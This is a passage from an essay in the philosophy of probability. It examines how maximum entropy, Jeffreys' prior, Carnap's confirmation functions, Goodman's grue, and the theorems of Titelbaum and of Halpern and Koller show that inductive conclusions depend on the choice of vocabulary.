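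For a continuous quantity with density f, the usual substitute is differential entropy, the integral of −f log f, and its value depends on the variable we use. For the cubes whose sides measure between 0 and 1 centimeter, if we use length, an even spread over lengths has entropy 0 and an even spread over areas has about −0.19, so the even spread over lengths has the higher entropy. If we use area, the values are about −0.31 and 0, so the even spread over areas has the higher entropy. Maximizing entropy therefore gives an even spread over whichever variable we started with.

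Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, examine whether the rule can do better for chords. They point out that the abstract of *The Well-Posed Problem* mentions maximum entropy, but the paper never calculates the entropy of a distribution of chords. They consider every probability distribution we could obtain by matching chords with points in another space, such as a line or a disc. Infinitely many of these distributions have unbounded entropy, so no single one ranks highest. The rule can still give a definite answer if all the distributions with unbounded entropy give long chords the same probability.

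But suppose one of the tied distributions gives long chords a probability above 1/2. Exchanging the roles of the long chords and the others produces another tied distribution that gives them a probability below 1/2. So if all the tied distributions agree, the probability of a long chord must be exactly 1/2. By the same reasoning, chords shorter than half the triangle's side must have a probability of 1/2, and so must chords between half the side and the whole side. These two groups include every chord that isn't long, so such chords have a total probability of 1, but it must also be 1/2. The tied distributions therefore either disagree, which is Bertrand's paradox again, or agree and lead to a contradiction.

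I think the exchange does ignore geometry. Shackel and Rowbottom treat the chords as a bare set that we can match with anything, regardless of the chords' lengths and positions. But it is hard to turn this objection into a defense. To exclude the odd matchings, we would need to choose a geometrical measure that the distributions have to respect, and using entropy was supposed to make that choice unnecessary. Shackel and Rowbottom add that excluding all distributions with unbounded entropy wouldn't be enough, because at least two of Bertrand's original distributions would still be tied for the maximum.

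### Jeffreys' prior

Statisticians face the same difficulty whenever they need a prior for an unknown quantity. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, found ways to avoid part of it. For a distance or another quantity that can only be positive, he used a density proportional to 1/r. According to *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025), this is the only assignment that stays the same when we multiply the scale by a constant. It also removes the conflict between length, area and volume, because a density of 1/r is flat over the logarithm of r, and the logarithm of a cube's face area is twice the logarithm of its side. If the sides were between 1 and 2 centimeters, the probability of a side of at most 1.5 would be about 0.585 by any of the three measures. But if the sides can be arbitrarily close to 0, as in the cube factory, the total probability is infinite instead of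 1. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* reports that many people distrust the 1/r prior for this reason.

In 1946 Jeffreys published a more general rule, which works well for a coin of unknown bias. If p is the probability that the coin lands heads, we might make every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. But gamblers use the odds, p/(1 − p), and statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds, which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. A flat prior on the log-odds puts far more weight than a flat prior on p on coins that nearly always land the same way. Like the 1/r prior, it has an infinite total, though it usually gives sensible results after we have seen both heads and tails.

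Jeffreys started from how much a toss can teach us. If the coin lands heads, the logarithm of the probability of that result is log p, and its slope is 1/p. If it lands tails, the slope is −1/(1 − p). A steep slope means that a small change in p makes a large difference to how well p explains the result. The average of the squared slope is called the Fisher information:

I(p) = p × 1/p² + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1/(p(1 − p)).

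Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of this, and for the coin it is 1/(π√(p(1 − p))).

The rule gives the same prior whether we apply it to p and translate the result to y = g(p), or apply it to y directly. The slope of the log-probability with respect to y is the old slope divided by g′(p), so the Fisher information is divided by g′(p)² and its square root by g′(p). Any density is also divided by g′(p) when we switch variables, as it was for the cubes. For the log-odds, g′(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), and both routes give a density of √(p(1 − p))/π. The rule "make the prior flat" fails this test because applying it to y gives a flat density, whereas translating a flat prior from p to y divides it by g′(p).

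The prior is itself flat over one variable, arcsin √p. Equal steps in this variable are about equally easy to detect by tossing the coin, whereas equal steps in p are not. With 100 tosses, the typical error in estimating p is about 0.05 for a fair coin but only 0.01 for a coin that lands heads one time in a hundred. We can derive this variable from Jeffreys' rule, but not from the principle of indifference.

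The three priors give different probabilities that the next toss will be heads, but the differences shrink as the tosses accumulate:

| Prior | After 1 head in 1 toss | After 3 heads in 10 | After 300 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on p | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.3004 |
| Jeffreys | 0.750 | 0.318 | 0.3002 |
| Flat on log-odds | 1 (as a limit) | 0.300 | 0.3000 |

Jeffreys' prior does depend on how we decide when to stop tossing, though. The calculation above assumed we had fixed the number of tosses in advance. Suppose we had instead decided to toss until the third head, and it came on the tenth toss. We would have the same record, three heads and seven tails, but this plan takes 3/p tosses on average, so we expect to learn more if the coin rarely lands heads. The Fisher information is now 3/p × 1/(p(1 − p)), and the prior becomes proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)). After the ten tosses, the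 probability of heads on the next one is 3/10.5, or about 0.286, compared with 0.318 under the original plan.

It seems strange for our expectations about a coin to depend on when we planned to stop tossing it. Many statisticians accept the likelihood principle, which says that the evidence in a result depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes it. Under both plans, the probability of this record varies across hypotheses in the same proportions, so by this principle we should treat the plans alike. Jeffreys' rule treats them differently. One can defend the rule by treating its prior as a neutral starting point for a particular experiment, rather than a description of anyone's beliefs about the coin. This is reasonable for a statistician who wants a standard method of analysis, especially since the effect of the stopping plan fades with more data. But the rule gives no prior to someone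 who wants to know what to expect from the coin before anybody has planned an experiment. It also can't determine how far a set of observations supports a general law unless we already have a formula for the probability of each observation, and Carnap had to begin without one.

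## Why do Carnap's degrees of confirmation change with the vocabulary?

Carnap thought we could work out by logic alone how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), he wrote c(h, e) for the degree to which evidence e confirms hypothesis h. This degree is 1 if e logically implies h and 0 if e rules h out. He thought of the values in between as partial implication, so c(h, e) = 3/4 means h is true in three quarters of the possibilities e leaves open, once we have decided how much each possibility counts.

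Carnap wrote in 1945 that the principle of indifference, which seems suited to making that decision, leads to contradictions and must be abandoned. In a later talk, *Inductive Logic and Science*, he viewed it more favorably. Critics had said that it derives knowledge of the world from ignorance. Carnap replied that when we call two events equally probable on some evidence, we mean only that the evidence bears the same logical relation to both, which is not a claim about the world. To make this exact, he needed a way to tell when two logical relations are alike, and he looked for it in the structure of a formal language.

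### Learning from experience

The earlier language has one predicate, B, and names for four individuals, a, b, c and d. Carnap called its 16 complete descriptions state descriptions. If we assign a probability to each, the probability m of any other sentence is the sum of the probabilities of the state descriptions in which it is true, and the degree to which e confirms h is c(h, e) = m(h and e)/m(e).

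The simplest choice is to give each state description a probability of 1/16. Suppose we find that a has B. Eight state descriptions remain, and b has B in four of them, so the probability that b has B is 1/2, the same as before we looked at a. If b and c turn out to have B as well, two state descriptions remain, and d has B in one of them, so the probability that d has B is still 1/2. Carnap gave an example with 101 individuals, in which we have examined 100 and all of them have the property. The probability that the last one has it is 1/2, and it would also be 1/2 if none of the 100 had it. Anyone who used this function, which philosophers usually write as c†, would never let past experience influence their expectations. Carnap believed that Wittgenstein had proposed it in the *Tractatus* without examining its consequences.

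Carnap's own function, c*, first assigns equal probabilities to structure descriptions, which specify how many individuals have B but not which ones. With four individuals, the number can be anything from 0 to 4, so there are five structure descriptions, each with probability 1/5. The function then divides each 1/5 equally among the state descriptions that fit. Only one state description has B true of all four individuals, so it gets the whole 1/5. Six have B true of exactly two, so each gets 1/30. Those with one or three instances of B get 1/20 each.

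Suppose again that a has B. The probability that a and b both have it is 1/5 + 1/20 + 1/20 + 1/30 = 1/3, and the probability that a has it is 1/2. Dividing the first by the second raises the probability that b has B from 1/2 to 2/3, because c* gives extra weight to worlds in which the individuals are alike.

Carnap thought there were compelling reasons to treat individuals equally, whatever their names, but not to treat structure descriptions equally, which differ in obvious ways. He said that only the consequences of c* could justify giving structure descriptions equal weight. Some of those consequences were impressive. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had doubted that any numerical measure could reflect the value of varied evidence. Carnap worked through Nagel's example and found that, under some plausible assumptions, 100 favorable cases divided evenly between two kinds of specimen confirm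 a law more than four times as strongly as 200 cases of which 198 are of one kind. This result matches scientists' preference for varied tests, although nobody had explicitly built that preference into c*.

### The cost of an extra word

The vocabulary comes in when a language has more than one predicate. If the predicates are B and "heavy", an individual can be of four kinds: B and heavy, B and not heavy, heavy and not B, or neither. In general, p predicates give κ = 2^p kinds, which Carnap called Q-properties. The width of a property M, written w_M, is the number of these kinds that have M. Suppose we have observed s individuals, of which s_M have M. Then c* gives the next individual a probability of

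(s_M + w_M)/(s + κ)

of having M. We can read this as adding κ imaginary observations to the real ones, one for each kind. Before we have observed anything, the probability is w_M/κ, which depends only on the language. As observations accumulate, it approaches s_M/s, the proportion observed.

A property's width is the number of kinds it covers, out of all the kinds that a particular language distinguishes. Carnap thought that neglect of width was one of the decisive defects of the older theory of probability, in which Laplace had given every property an initial probability of 1/2, however specific or vague. It does seem absurd to expect something red, round and heavy as strongly as something red, round or heavy, and Carnap's rule gives these initial probabilities of 1/8 and 7/8. But a property's width changes when somebody adds a word to the language.

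With B as the only predicate, κ is 2 and the width of B is 1, so after one individual with B the formula gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3, as before. If we add "heavy" to the language without observing whether anything is heavy, there are four kinds, two of which have B, and the probability that the next individual has B falls to (1 + 2)/(1 + 4) = 3/5. If we also add "magnetic", it falls to (1 + 4)/(1 + 8) = 5/9. With p predicates it is (1 + 2^(p−1))/(1 + 2^p), which approaches 1/2 as p grows. So adding irrelevant predicates can bring c* as close as we like to 1/2, the value given by c†, which Carnap rejected because it doesn't allow learning from experience.

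More evidence will overcome this in any one language, but the amount we need grows without limit as we add predicates. Suppose every individual observed so far has had B, and we want the probability that the next one has B to be 0.9. The formula then requires 4κ observations, which is 8 with one predicate and 4,096 with ten.

General laws suffer more than predictions about single cases. Suppose there are 100 individuals and the first 50 all have B:

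| Predicates in the language | Next individual has B | All 100 have B |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.981 | 0.505 |
| B and one more | 0.963 | 0.262 |
| B and two more | 0.931 | 0.077 |

The last column comes from Carnap's formula for laws, which gives every such law a probability of 0 if there are infinitely many individuals. He answered that an engineer who relies on a law needs it to hold for her bridge, not for the whole universe. Carnap said that a stronger law should get less confirmation from the same evidence, and he measured a law's strength by the number of kinds it excludes. "Everything has B" excludes one kind in the first of these languages and four in the last, so it counts as a stronger law in the last, even though its meaning for the same 100 individuals is identical in both.

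### Fixing λ

In 1952 Carnap published a whole range of confirmation functions, of which c* is one. Kaneko (2012), in *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic*, gives the general formula in the same notation:

(s_M + λ × w_M/κ)/(s + λ).

The parameter λ is the weight of the imaginary observations. As λ grows without limit, real observations stop affecting the probability and we get c† again. If λ is 0, the probability is just the observed proportion, s_M/s. Setting λ equal to κ gives c*, so every new predicate doubles the weight of the imaginary observations, which is what goes wrong when we add "heavy" and "magnetic".

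We can prevent this change by choosing one value of λ for all languages. The width of B is half of κ however many independent predicates we add, so with λ = 2, the probability that a second individual has B, given that the first does, is always (1 + 2 × 1/2)/(1 + 2) = 2/3.

Pure inductive logic, a branch of mathematics that grew out of Carnap's work, has a general condition for keeping probabilities the same when the vocabulary grows. In *Language Invariance and Spectrum Exchangeability in Inductive Logic*, Landes, Paris and Vencovská (2008) call a probability function language invariant if it belongs to a family with one function for each finite language, and whenever one language is part of another, their two functions agree on the sentences of the smaller language. They argue that we have no grounds for supposing that our present language already includes every relation there is, so rational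 beliefs should be able to survive its extension.

Their main construction also helps explain why a fixed λ works. It gives each individual a hidden color. An individual whose color has come up before has all the same properties as the earlier one, while an individual with a new color gets its properties at random. They also allow a special color, black, that always counts as new. Adding a predicate to the language gives each new color one more random property and doesn't change the probabilities for the old predicates. Carnap's functions with a fixed λ fit this picture. After s observations, the next individual copies one of the earlier ones with probability s/(s + λ) and otherwise gets random properties. With λ = 2, after one individual with B, the probability that the next has B is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

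The function c* for any one language also meets the condition, because in that language it is the same as a function with a fixed λ. That λ is 2 for a language with one predicate and 4 for a language with two. The failure comes from using c* in every language, because λ then changes each time we add a predicate.

Fixing λ requires someone to choose its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that an arbitrary choice fits badly with the claim that Carnap's notion of probability is a logical one. In 1952 Carnap compared an inductive method to a saw or a car, which we replace when we find one that suits us better, though he later preferred to base the choice on more general principles.

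A fixed λ also fails when we divide a property, as with the book of unknown color, instead of adding an unrelated one. With λ = 2, someone whose only words are "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of 2/3 after one red thing and 11/12 after ten. Someone who divides "not red" into "blue" and "green" gives it (1 + 2/3)/3 = 5/9 after one and 8/9 after ten.

This problem is milder than the one with c*, however, because the language affects the result only through w_M/κ, which always lies between 0 and 1. Two people who agree on λ and on how to describe their observations can therefore never differ by more than λ/(s + λ), whatever words they use to divide up the remaining possibilities. This limit, which c* lacks, is less than 0.02 after 100 observations when λ = 2.

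### Green and grue

The limit assumes that both people count the same things as instances of M. *A Query on Confirmation* (Goodman, 1946) shows that their predictions can conflict if they don't. Suppose we draw a marble from a bowl every day for 99 days, ending on VE day, and all of them are red. We naturally expect the next one to be red. Now let S mean "drawn by VE day and red, or drawn later and not red". All 99 marbles also have S, so by Carnap's rule someone whose only predicate is S should expect the next marble to have S. But a marble drawn after VE day has S only if it isn't red.

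Goodman later used emeralds as his example. Call an emerald grue if it is green and someone has examined it by today, or if it is not green and nobody has. (In the usual version, unexamined grue emeralds are blue.) Suppose we have examined ten emeralds and all are green. What is the probability that the next one, which nobody has examined yet, is green?

If "green" is the only predicate, the formula gives the next emerald a probability of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 11/12 of being green. If "grue" is the only predicate, all ten emeralds are grue, so the next one has a probability of 11/12 of being grue. An unexamined emerald is grue only if it is not green, so its probability of being green is only 1/12. More evidence makes the disagreement worse, and after 1,000 green emeralds the two probabilities of green are about 0.999 and 0.001.

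Neither of the two features of Carnap's theory that Goodman considered rules this out. Carnap required basic predicates to be logically independent, so "red" and S cannot both be basic in the same language, but a language with S alone is as admissible as one with "red" alone. Width does not exclude S either, because every basic predicate has the same width.

Even if we are sure that "green" is a better word than "grue", c* cannot favor it, because c* works entirely by counting combinations of symbols, and the two words are exactly alike in that respect. We define "grue" in terms of when someone examined the emerald, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "examined" could define "green" in the same way: a green emerald is one that is examined and grue, or unexamined and not grue.

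We could use a language in which we can say everything relevant, with both "green" and "examined" as basic predicates, but then our sample wouldn't affect the probability that an unexamined emerald is green. There are now four kinds of emerald, and all ten in our sample are green and examined. When we already know that an emerald is unexamined, Carnap has a version of the formula that counts only the observed individuals that share that property. None of our ten emeralds does, and one of the two kinds of unexamined emerald is green, so the probability is (0 + 1)/(0 + 2) = 1/2. It would still be 1/2 after we had examined a million green emeralds, and fixing λ doesn't change it.

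If we replace "green" with "grue" in this language and keep "examined", the answer is still 1/2. The four kinds are the same under different names, since a green unexamined emerald is a non-grue unexamined one. So c* is invariant under this change here, but only because it lets us learn nothing about unexamined emeralds. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, proves in general that evidence cannot favor one hypothesis over another, beyond what it entails, unless certain properties are treated as special.

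Goodman's paper has another example, in which the predicates are ordinary and the choice of individuals makes the difference. A machine tosses out one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After 96 tosses, we want the probability that the next three will be non-red, non-red and red. If each toss is an individual, Carnap's c* gives 65/98 × 66/99 × 33/100, or about 0.15. If each run of three tosses is an individual, and the only predicate is "non-red, then non-red, then red", all 32 runs have had it, and c* gives the next run a probability of 33/34, or about 0.97. We can't solve this by always including the pattern in our description, because even if the 96 tosses had shown no regularity, we could treat the whole sequence as a single individual, and c* would give a probability of 2/3 that the next 96 tosses repeat it exactly.

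The problem also arises without artificial words like "grue". Glennan (1994), in *Why There Can't be a Logic of Induction*, points out that c* is reasonable for drawing balls from an urn but not for tossing a coin. After drawing one white ball, it makes sense to expect another because the urn may hold mostly white balls, but after one toss of heads, we still think the probability of heads is about 1/2. The two experiments have the same description in Carnap's language, so Glennan concludes that our beliefs about the mechanism determine which function to use.

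Carnap could answer, as Glennan expects, that we have left out most of our evidence. We have seen many coins tossed, and if we include 1,000 earlier tosses, half of them heads, c* gives about 0.5005 for the next toss instead of 2/3. But if we add a predicate for "toss of this coin", Carnap's formula counts only tosses of this coin, of which there has been one, and the probability is 2/3 again. People who reason well about coins treat tosses of other coins as relevant, but not because of how many predicates they have for coins.

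### Can invariance be a requirement?

Wesley Salmon thought dependence on language was enough to disqualify a rule of induction. Salmon (1963), in *On Vindicating Induction*, used a "criterion of linguistic invariance" to defend a rule that Hans Reichenbach had proposed for estimating long-run frequencies. Under this rule, which Hacking (1965) calls the "straight rule" in *Salmon's Vindication*, if m of the n things we have observed are green, we estimate that m/n of all such things are green.

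Reichenbach had argued that a sensible method should approach the true frequency as the data accumulate. Carnap accepted this, but pointed out that infinitely many rules do so, including his own. Salmon's criterion was meant to eliminate all of them except the straight rule. Among Carnap's functions, it excludes those with λ greater than 0, because they pull the estimate toward w_M/κ, which changes when we divide "not red" into "blue" and "green". The straight rule is the case λ = 0, where this division doesn't affect the estimate.

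Carnap had already considered and rejected this rule. If we have seen three swans and all were white, the rule gives a probability of 1 that the next swan is white. Salmon was estimating long-run frequencies, and the best estimate of a frequency need not be a safe basis for betting on the next case. His rule is therefore a poor substitute for c*, which Carnap wanted people to use when deciding how to bet.

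The straight rule does no better with emeralds. All ten emeralds we have examined are both green and grue, so the rule estimates that 100% of emeralds are green and 100% are grue. These estimates contradict each other, because in an endless series of emeralds all but a finite number are still unexamined today, and none of those can be both green and grue. Salmon knew this, and argued that suitable restrictions on the predicates would free the rule of contradiction. So he too had to separate good vocabularies from bad ones before his rule could work. He did show that a rule can give the same results in all the good vocabularies, which is valuable, but the same restrictions would also exclude "grue" from Carnap's system.

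In *Descriptive completeness and inductive methods*, Lehrer (1963) defended c* by arguing that it gives incompatible results in two languages only when at least one of them is not complete enough. A rule can then select the more complete language, or a third that is more complete than either, and two equally complete languages never conflict. The emeralds fit this account well. A language with only "green" gives 11/12 and one with only "grue" gives 1/12, but a language with "green" and "examined" can express more than either, and replacing "green" with "grue" in that language doesn't change the result.

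But completeness removes the conflict without giving us a believable answer. For the emeralds, the more complete language gives 1/2, so we have learned nothing. For the coin, it gives 2/3, which is also wrong. And if we can always make a language more complete by adding words like "heavy" and "magnetic", the answer under Lehrer's rule falls from 2/3 to 3/5 to 5/9 and on toward 1/2. To stop this, we would need a language that already has a word for every basic property in the world, and no one making a prediction has one.

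Hacking built versions of Carnap's systems that do not depend on which predicates or properties we call basic. He connected the problem with another common criticism, that Carnap's function gives a number for every pair of sentences, even when the evidence has no bearing on the hypothesis. In Hacking's versions, c(h, e) has a value only when the evidence bears on the hypothesis. Roughly, this might help because, if we ask only whether things have B, we can always work with the two possibilities "B" and "not B". After one instance of B, the probability that the next thing has B is then 2/3, no matter what other words the language contains.

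The resulting theory often gives no answer. That may be an improvement, since the trouble in the closed box and the cube factory began when someone insisted on a number. But the theory requires us to know already when evidence bears on a hypothesis, which is much of what people had hoped to learn from a theory of confirmation. The language invariance of Landes and colleagues avoids that difficulty because it is a weaker requirement. It compares a language only with larger ones that keep all its predicates, so it permits one family of functions built on "green" and another built on "grue".

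### Carnap's defense

Carnap accepted that c* depends on the language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote in 1950 that the degree of confirmation is relative to the evidence and also, like every other semantic concept, to the language system. In his view, scientists have to adopt a framework, which includes a vocabulary and rules of reasoning, before they can test anything. A statement such as "c(h, e) = 2/3" is then true or false by virtue of the framework alone. On this view, the two answers about the emerald are as compatible as two distances measured from different cities, and choosing between "green" and "grue" is a practical question about which framework to adopt.

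This makes the theory consistent but much less informative. Someone betting on the color of the next emerald has to choose one number. Distances from different cities fit together on one map, but 11/12 and 1/12 conflict, just as the two answers about the closed box did. When Carnap's theory gives the sensible answer, it is because we have already decided to classify emeralds by whether they are green. Carnap acknowledged that choosing an adequate framework for inductive reasoning was an important problem.

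He also never claimed to have finished. He said in 1950 that c* might not be the best explicatum possible, and that he was developing it mainly to have a concrete example. Carnap described his rules as covering a simple language for qualitative descriptions, without measured quantities such as temperature, and left the language of science as a whole for the future. So it would be unfair to say that he mistook a definition for a complete analysis. (Hilary Putnam's objection that every computable function of this kind must miss some computable pattern was a separate one.)

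In his last work, some of it published after his death in 1970, Carnap tried to supply part of what was missing by adding quality spaces, such as a space of colors, in which similar qualities lie close together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two new kinds of parameter, one for how much of the space a quality takes up and the other for how similar two qualities are. c* treats scarlet, crimson and green as equally different, but with the similarity parameter, seeing a scarlet flower can raise our expectation of a crimson one more than our expectation of a green one.

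Quality spaces can also deal with "not red". Suppose red takes up a sixth of the color space, and we use this fraction in place of w_M/κ. With λ = 2, the probability of red after ten red things is (10 + 2 × 1/6)/12, or about 0.86, whether we have one word for the other colors or fifty. "Grue" is also easier to exclude, because it doesn't correspond to any region of the color space. Whether a thing is grue depends partly on whether someone has examined it, and Carnap separated such mixed predicates from purely descriptive ones.

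But we have to measure the space before we can say that red takes up a sixth of it, and wavelength and frequency give different fractions, as they did for the book covers. We could instead use psychologists' measurements of how similar colors look to people. That would give a definite answer for human beings, but it would no longer be a matter of logic, and it is not obvious why human eyesight should determine how strongly ten emeralds support a claim about the next one. Scientists have often changed their vocabulary after finding that similar-looking things behave differently, and a confirmation function that takes the vocabulary as given cannot represent that kind of learning from experience.

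## Can any theory of evidence be independent of the language it is stated in?

Carnap's functions can't distinguish "green" from "grue" because they work only with patterns of symbols. Titelbaum argues that no theory of evidence can do better without a preferred vocabulary, even a subtler one that doesn't rely on formal languages. Halpern and Koller prove something similar about methods of drawing conclusions from probabilities. If they are right, we can't reject a theory of evidence merely because it depends on a choice of vocabulary, since its rivals will too.

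### What Titelbaum proves

Many philosophers believe that a body of evidence can favor one hypothesis over another, regardless of who considers it. Titelbaum calls this an evidential favoring relation and assumes very little about it. If the evidence favors one hypothesis over a second, it can't also favor the second over the first. But favoring need not come in degrees, and the evidence may leave some pairs of hypotheses unranked.

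He calls the relation substantive if it sometimes goes beyond deduction. Suppose we draw a ball at random from an urn of ten balls numbered 1 to 10, and learn that its number is at most 5. This evidence favors "the number is odd" over "the number is from 4 to 7", because three of the five remaining numbers are odd and only two are from 4 to 7. But it doesn't prove or refute either hypothesis.

The other condition is that the relation treats permutations of predicates identically. Suppose all we know about a stone is that it is heavy, and we want to compare the hypotheses that it is round and that it is smooth. Swapping the words "round" and "smooth" turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence unchanged. If a relation favored "round" here, that bias wouldn't come from the evidence. A relation meets the condition if it never favors either hypothesis in such a case, provided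 the language is detailed enough to express whatever matters to the comparison.

Titelbaum proves that no favoring relation can meet both conditions. He shows how to build, for any evidence and any two logically independent hypotheses, a language that swaps the hypotheses and leaves the evidence unchanged.

### Making two hypotheses trade places

We can carry out his construction for the urn. The numbers 1 and 3 fit the evidence and are odd, but are not from 4 to 7. The number 4 fits the evidence and is from 4 to 7, but is not odd. To swap the hypotheses, we need to exchange 1 and 3 with two possibilities like 4, but 4 is the only one.

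Titelbaum solves this by using an unrelated property to divide a possibility. Suppose someone also tosses a coin twice. We can then count "4, and the first toss is heads" and "4, and the first toss is tails" as two possibilities, and exchange them with 1 and 3. We also exchange 6 with 9, since neither fits the evidence and each fits only one hypothesis. We leave 2, 5 and 7 where they are. This turns the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 into 4 with heads, 4 with tails, 5, 7 and 6, which are the numbers from 4 to 7. It also turns the numbers from 4 to 7 into the odd numbers, while the evidence still covers 1 to 5.

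We now need a language in which this exchange amounts to swapping two predicates. Four predicates, F, G, B and C, give 16 complete descriptions, which we can assign as follows:

| | F and G | F only | G only | Neither F nor G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 2 | 6 | 9 | 8, two heads |
| B only | 5 | 4, first toss heads | 1 | 8, heads then tails |
| C only | 7 | 4, first toss tails | 3 | 8, tails then heads |
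| Neither B nor C | 10, two heads | 10, one head | 10, no heads | 8, two tails |

Swapping F and G exchanges the two middle columns and leaves the outer ones unchanged. It also exchanges two of the possibilities for 10, but this doesn't matter because 10 doesn't fit the evidence or either hypothesis. The four predicates are logically independent, and we can use them to say anything we could say before about the number on the ball.

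If we give the 16 descriptions equal probability, as Carnap's c† does, six of them fit the evidence. Three of these have an odd number and three have a number from 4 to 7, so each hypothesis has probability 1/2. When the ten numbers were equally likely, the probabilities were 3/5 and 2/5. To recover that sensible answer, we have to treat the number on the ball as more important than F and G. Saying that someone shook the urn well doesn't help, because we can add that to the evidence and repeat the construction.

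Our verdict can still stay the same when we change languages, if we first translate every statement about F and G into one about numbers. We would then always get 3/5 and 2/5. Titelbaum defines favoring as a relation between propositions, so whether it holds doesn't depend on the language we use to express them. But we get this kind of invariance only if we have already decided that numbers are the right thing to translate into.

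The result applies to informal judgment as well as to formal theories. Titelbaum treats the process that produces verdicts as a black box, so it could be a formula, a search for the best explanation or an expert's intuition. Any such process whose verdicts go beyond deduction must treat some properties as special before it receives any evidence.

The proof doesn't cover the choice between a hypothesis and its negation. One of the two must include the description that affirms every predicate. Swapping predicates doesn't change this description, so no swap can turn one hypothesis into the other. This gap seems minor, since scientists usually compare hypotheses that could all be wrong.

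Titelbaum takes more seriously the limitation that his languages can't express "all" or "some", or relations between properties, such as the fact that scarlet is more like crimson than like green. Perhaps evidence of this kind could favor a hypothesis without any prior bias. He answers that evidence about simple facts would then never favor anything beyond what it entailed, and a creature that could perceive only simple facts would have no reason to expect one thing rather than another. That consequence is hard to believe, but its implausibility doesn't prove that his result holds for richer languages, and he regards extending the result to them as the obvious next step.

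### How much can a fully invariant method infer?

Halpern and Koller study methods that start from a set of known facts and probabilities. Many probability assignments may fit this information. A method selects from these and concludes whatever is true in all those it selects. Deduction selects every assignment that fits, and maximum entropy selects the one with the highest entropy, if there is one.

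They require a translation between two descriptions to be faithful, which means that it preserves "not" and "or", and that one statement implies another exactly when the first's translation implies the second's. We couldn't translate both "red" and "round" as "heavy", for example, because that would add the information that all red things are round. A method is representation independent if it is invariant under every faithful translation.

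This is too much to ask. If we start only from plain facts, without probabilities, a representation-independent method adds almost nothing to what we could deduce. For any statement the facts don't settle, we can conclude at most that its probability is between 0 and 1.

To see why, suppose a method gives "colorful" a probability of more than 1/100 when we know nothing. Consider a marble that has exactly one of 100 colors. We can faithfully translate "colorful" as "has color 1" and "not colorful" as "has one of the other 99", so the method must give color 1 a probability of more than 1/100. We could equally have translated "colorful" as having any other color, so all 100 colors must have probabilities above 1/100, and these add up to more than 1. We can rule out any smaller minimum by using more colors, and any maximum below 1 by applying the argument to "not colorful". The book of unknown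 color, whose three colors had probabilities adding up to 3/2, was a small case of this.

If we start from probabilities, a representation-independent method can sometimes go beyond deduction. But Halpern and Koller prove that no such method can treat unrelated matters as independent by default, multiplying their probabilities until we learn otherwise, as we usually do. For example, suppose we know only that the probability of rain is between 1/3 and 2/3, and we are about to toss a coin of unknown bias. Let "match" mean that it rains and the coin lands heads, or that it stays dry and the coin lands tails. If the weather and the coin are independent, the probability of a match is also between 1/3 and 2/3, whatever the coin's bias. If we replace the coin with a four-sided die, we can faithfully translate "match" as "the die lands on 1" without changing what we know about the rain, so a representation-independent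 method must give 1 a probability of at least 1/3. The same is true of 2, 3 and 4, so the probabilities add up to at least 4/3, which is impossible.

One method that does pass their test works like deduction except in one case. If our information amounts to some event having a probability of at least 1/4, it lets us conclude that the probability is at least 1/3. This rule is fully representation independent on finite sets of possibilities, but we have no reason to believe that conclusion. So complete invariance isn't enough to make a method of inference good either. Halpern and Koller add that the modified rule Salmon proposed to satisfy his criterion of linguistic invariance cannot be representation independent in their sense.

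Maximum entropy can give different probabilities when the same knowledge is stated in different words. Suppose we know only that if something is a bird, the probability that it flies is 1/2. If our words are "bird" and "flies", there are four possibilities. The entropy is greatest when each has a probability of 1/4, so the probability that something is a bird is 1/2. If our words are "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three possibilities: a flying bird, a bird that doesn't fly, and something that isn't a bird. Each gets a probability of 1/3, so the probability of a bird rises to 2/3.

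The method in effect starts from a uniform prior and changes it as little as possible to fit our information. It is therefore invariant under exactly those faithful translations that preserve the uniform prior, such as those that split every possibility into the same number of new ones. In the bird example, moving from three possibilities to four splits only "not a bird", into things that fly and things that don't, so it does not preserve the uniform prior.

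### Choosing the invariances

Halpern and Koller recommend deciding which translations are reasonable and requiring invariance only under those. Their main tool is a theorem that if a set of priors is invariant under a translation before we have any information, it remains invariant after we update, provided we change each prior as little as possible to fit what we learn. We can therefore choose the translations first and then look for priors that are invariant under them.

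For example, we might sort our vocabulary by topic, with color words in one group and words for kinds of bird in another, and use every prior under which the topics are independent. This method treats color as irrelevant to species until we learn of a connection. It is invariant under any faithful translation within a topic, such as from "colorful" to "red or blue or green", but not under translations that mix color words with bird words. However, if all our information is about color, the only conclusions about color we can draw with this method are those we could already deduce.

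The statistician Peter Walley, whom Halpern and Koller also discuss, found a compromise that permits more learning. He represents ignorance about a bag of marbles with a set of priors instead of a single one. In Carnap's formula, this means fixing λ and letting the fraction w_M/κ take every value between 0 and 1. With λ = 2, the probability of red can be anything from 0 to 1 before we draw a marble. After 100 draws with 40 reds, it lies between 40/102 and 42/102, or about 0.39 and 0.41. We get a range instead of a single number, but the range is the same whether we have one word for the other colors or fifty.

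Full invariance would rule out every useful theory of induction, so lacking it doesn't by itself show that a theory is a premature formalization. It is more reasonable to require invariance under changes that are irrelevant under the concept being formalized. Adding "magnetic" to our language when we haven't observed whether anything is magnetic seems irrelevant to how strongly we should expect B, so it counts against c* that the probability of B changes. But we can't require a theory to treat green and grue alike, because any theory that goes beyond deduction has to treat some properties differently from others.

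The danger is that people could excuse any failure by saying that the new language was relevantly different. Halpern and Koller give an example that helps to guard against this. Suppose two robots have different sensors, and so different vocabularies, but both can describe the distance to a tree. It would be strange for them to have different expectations about that distance before either has made an observation, and just as strange for them to trade expectations if they traded sensors. The difference could be justified if the robots' designers chose the sensors based on something they knew about the environment, but we can then ask what they knew. Recomputing an example in another vocabulary may still take only an afternoon, but deciding whether the change was relevant can take much longer.

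### Where could the preference come from?

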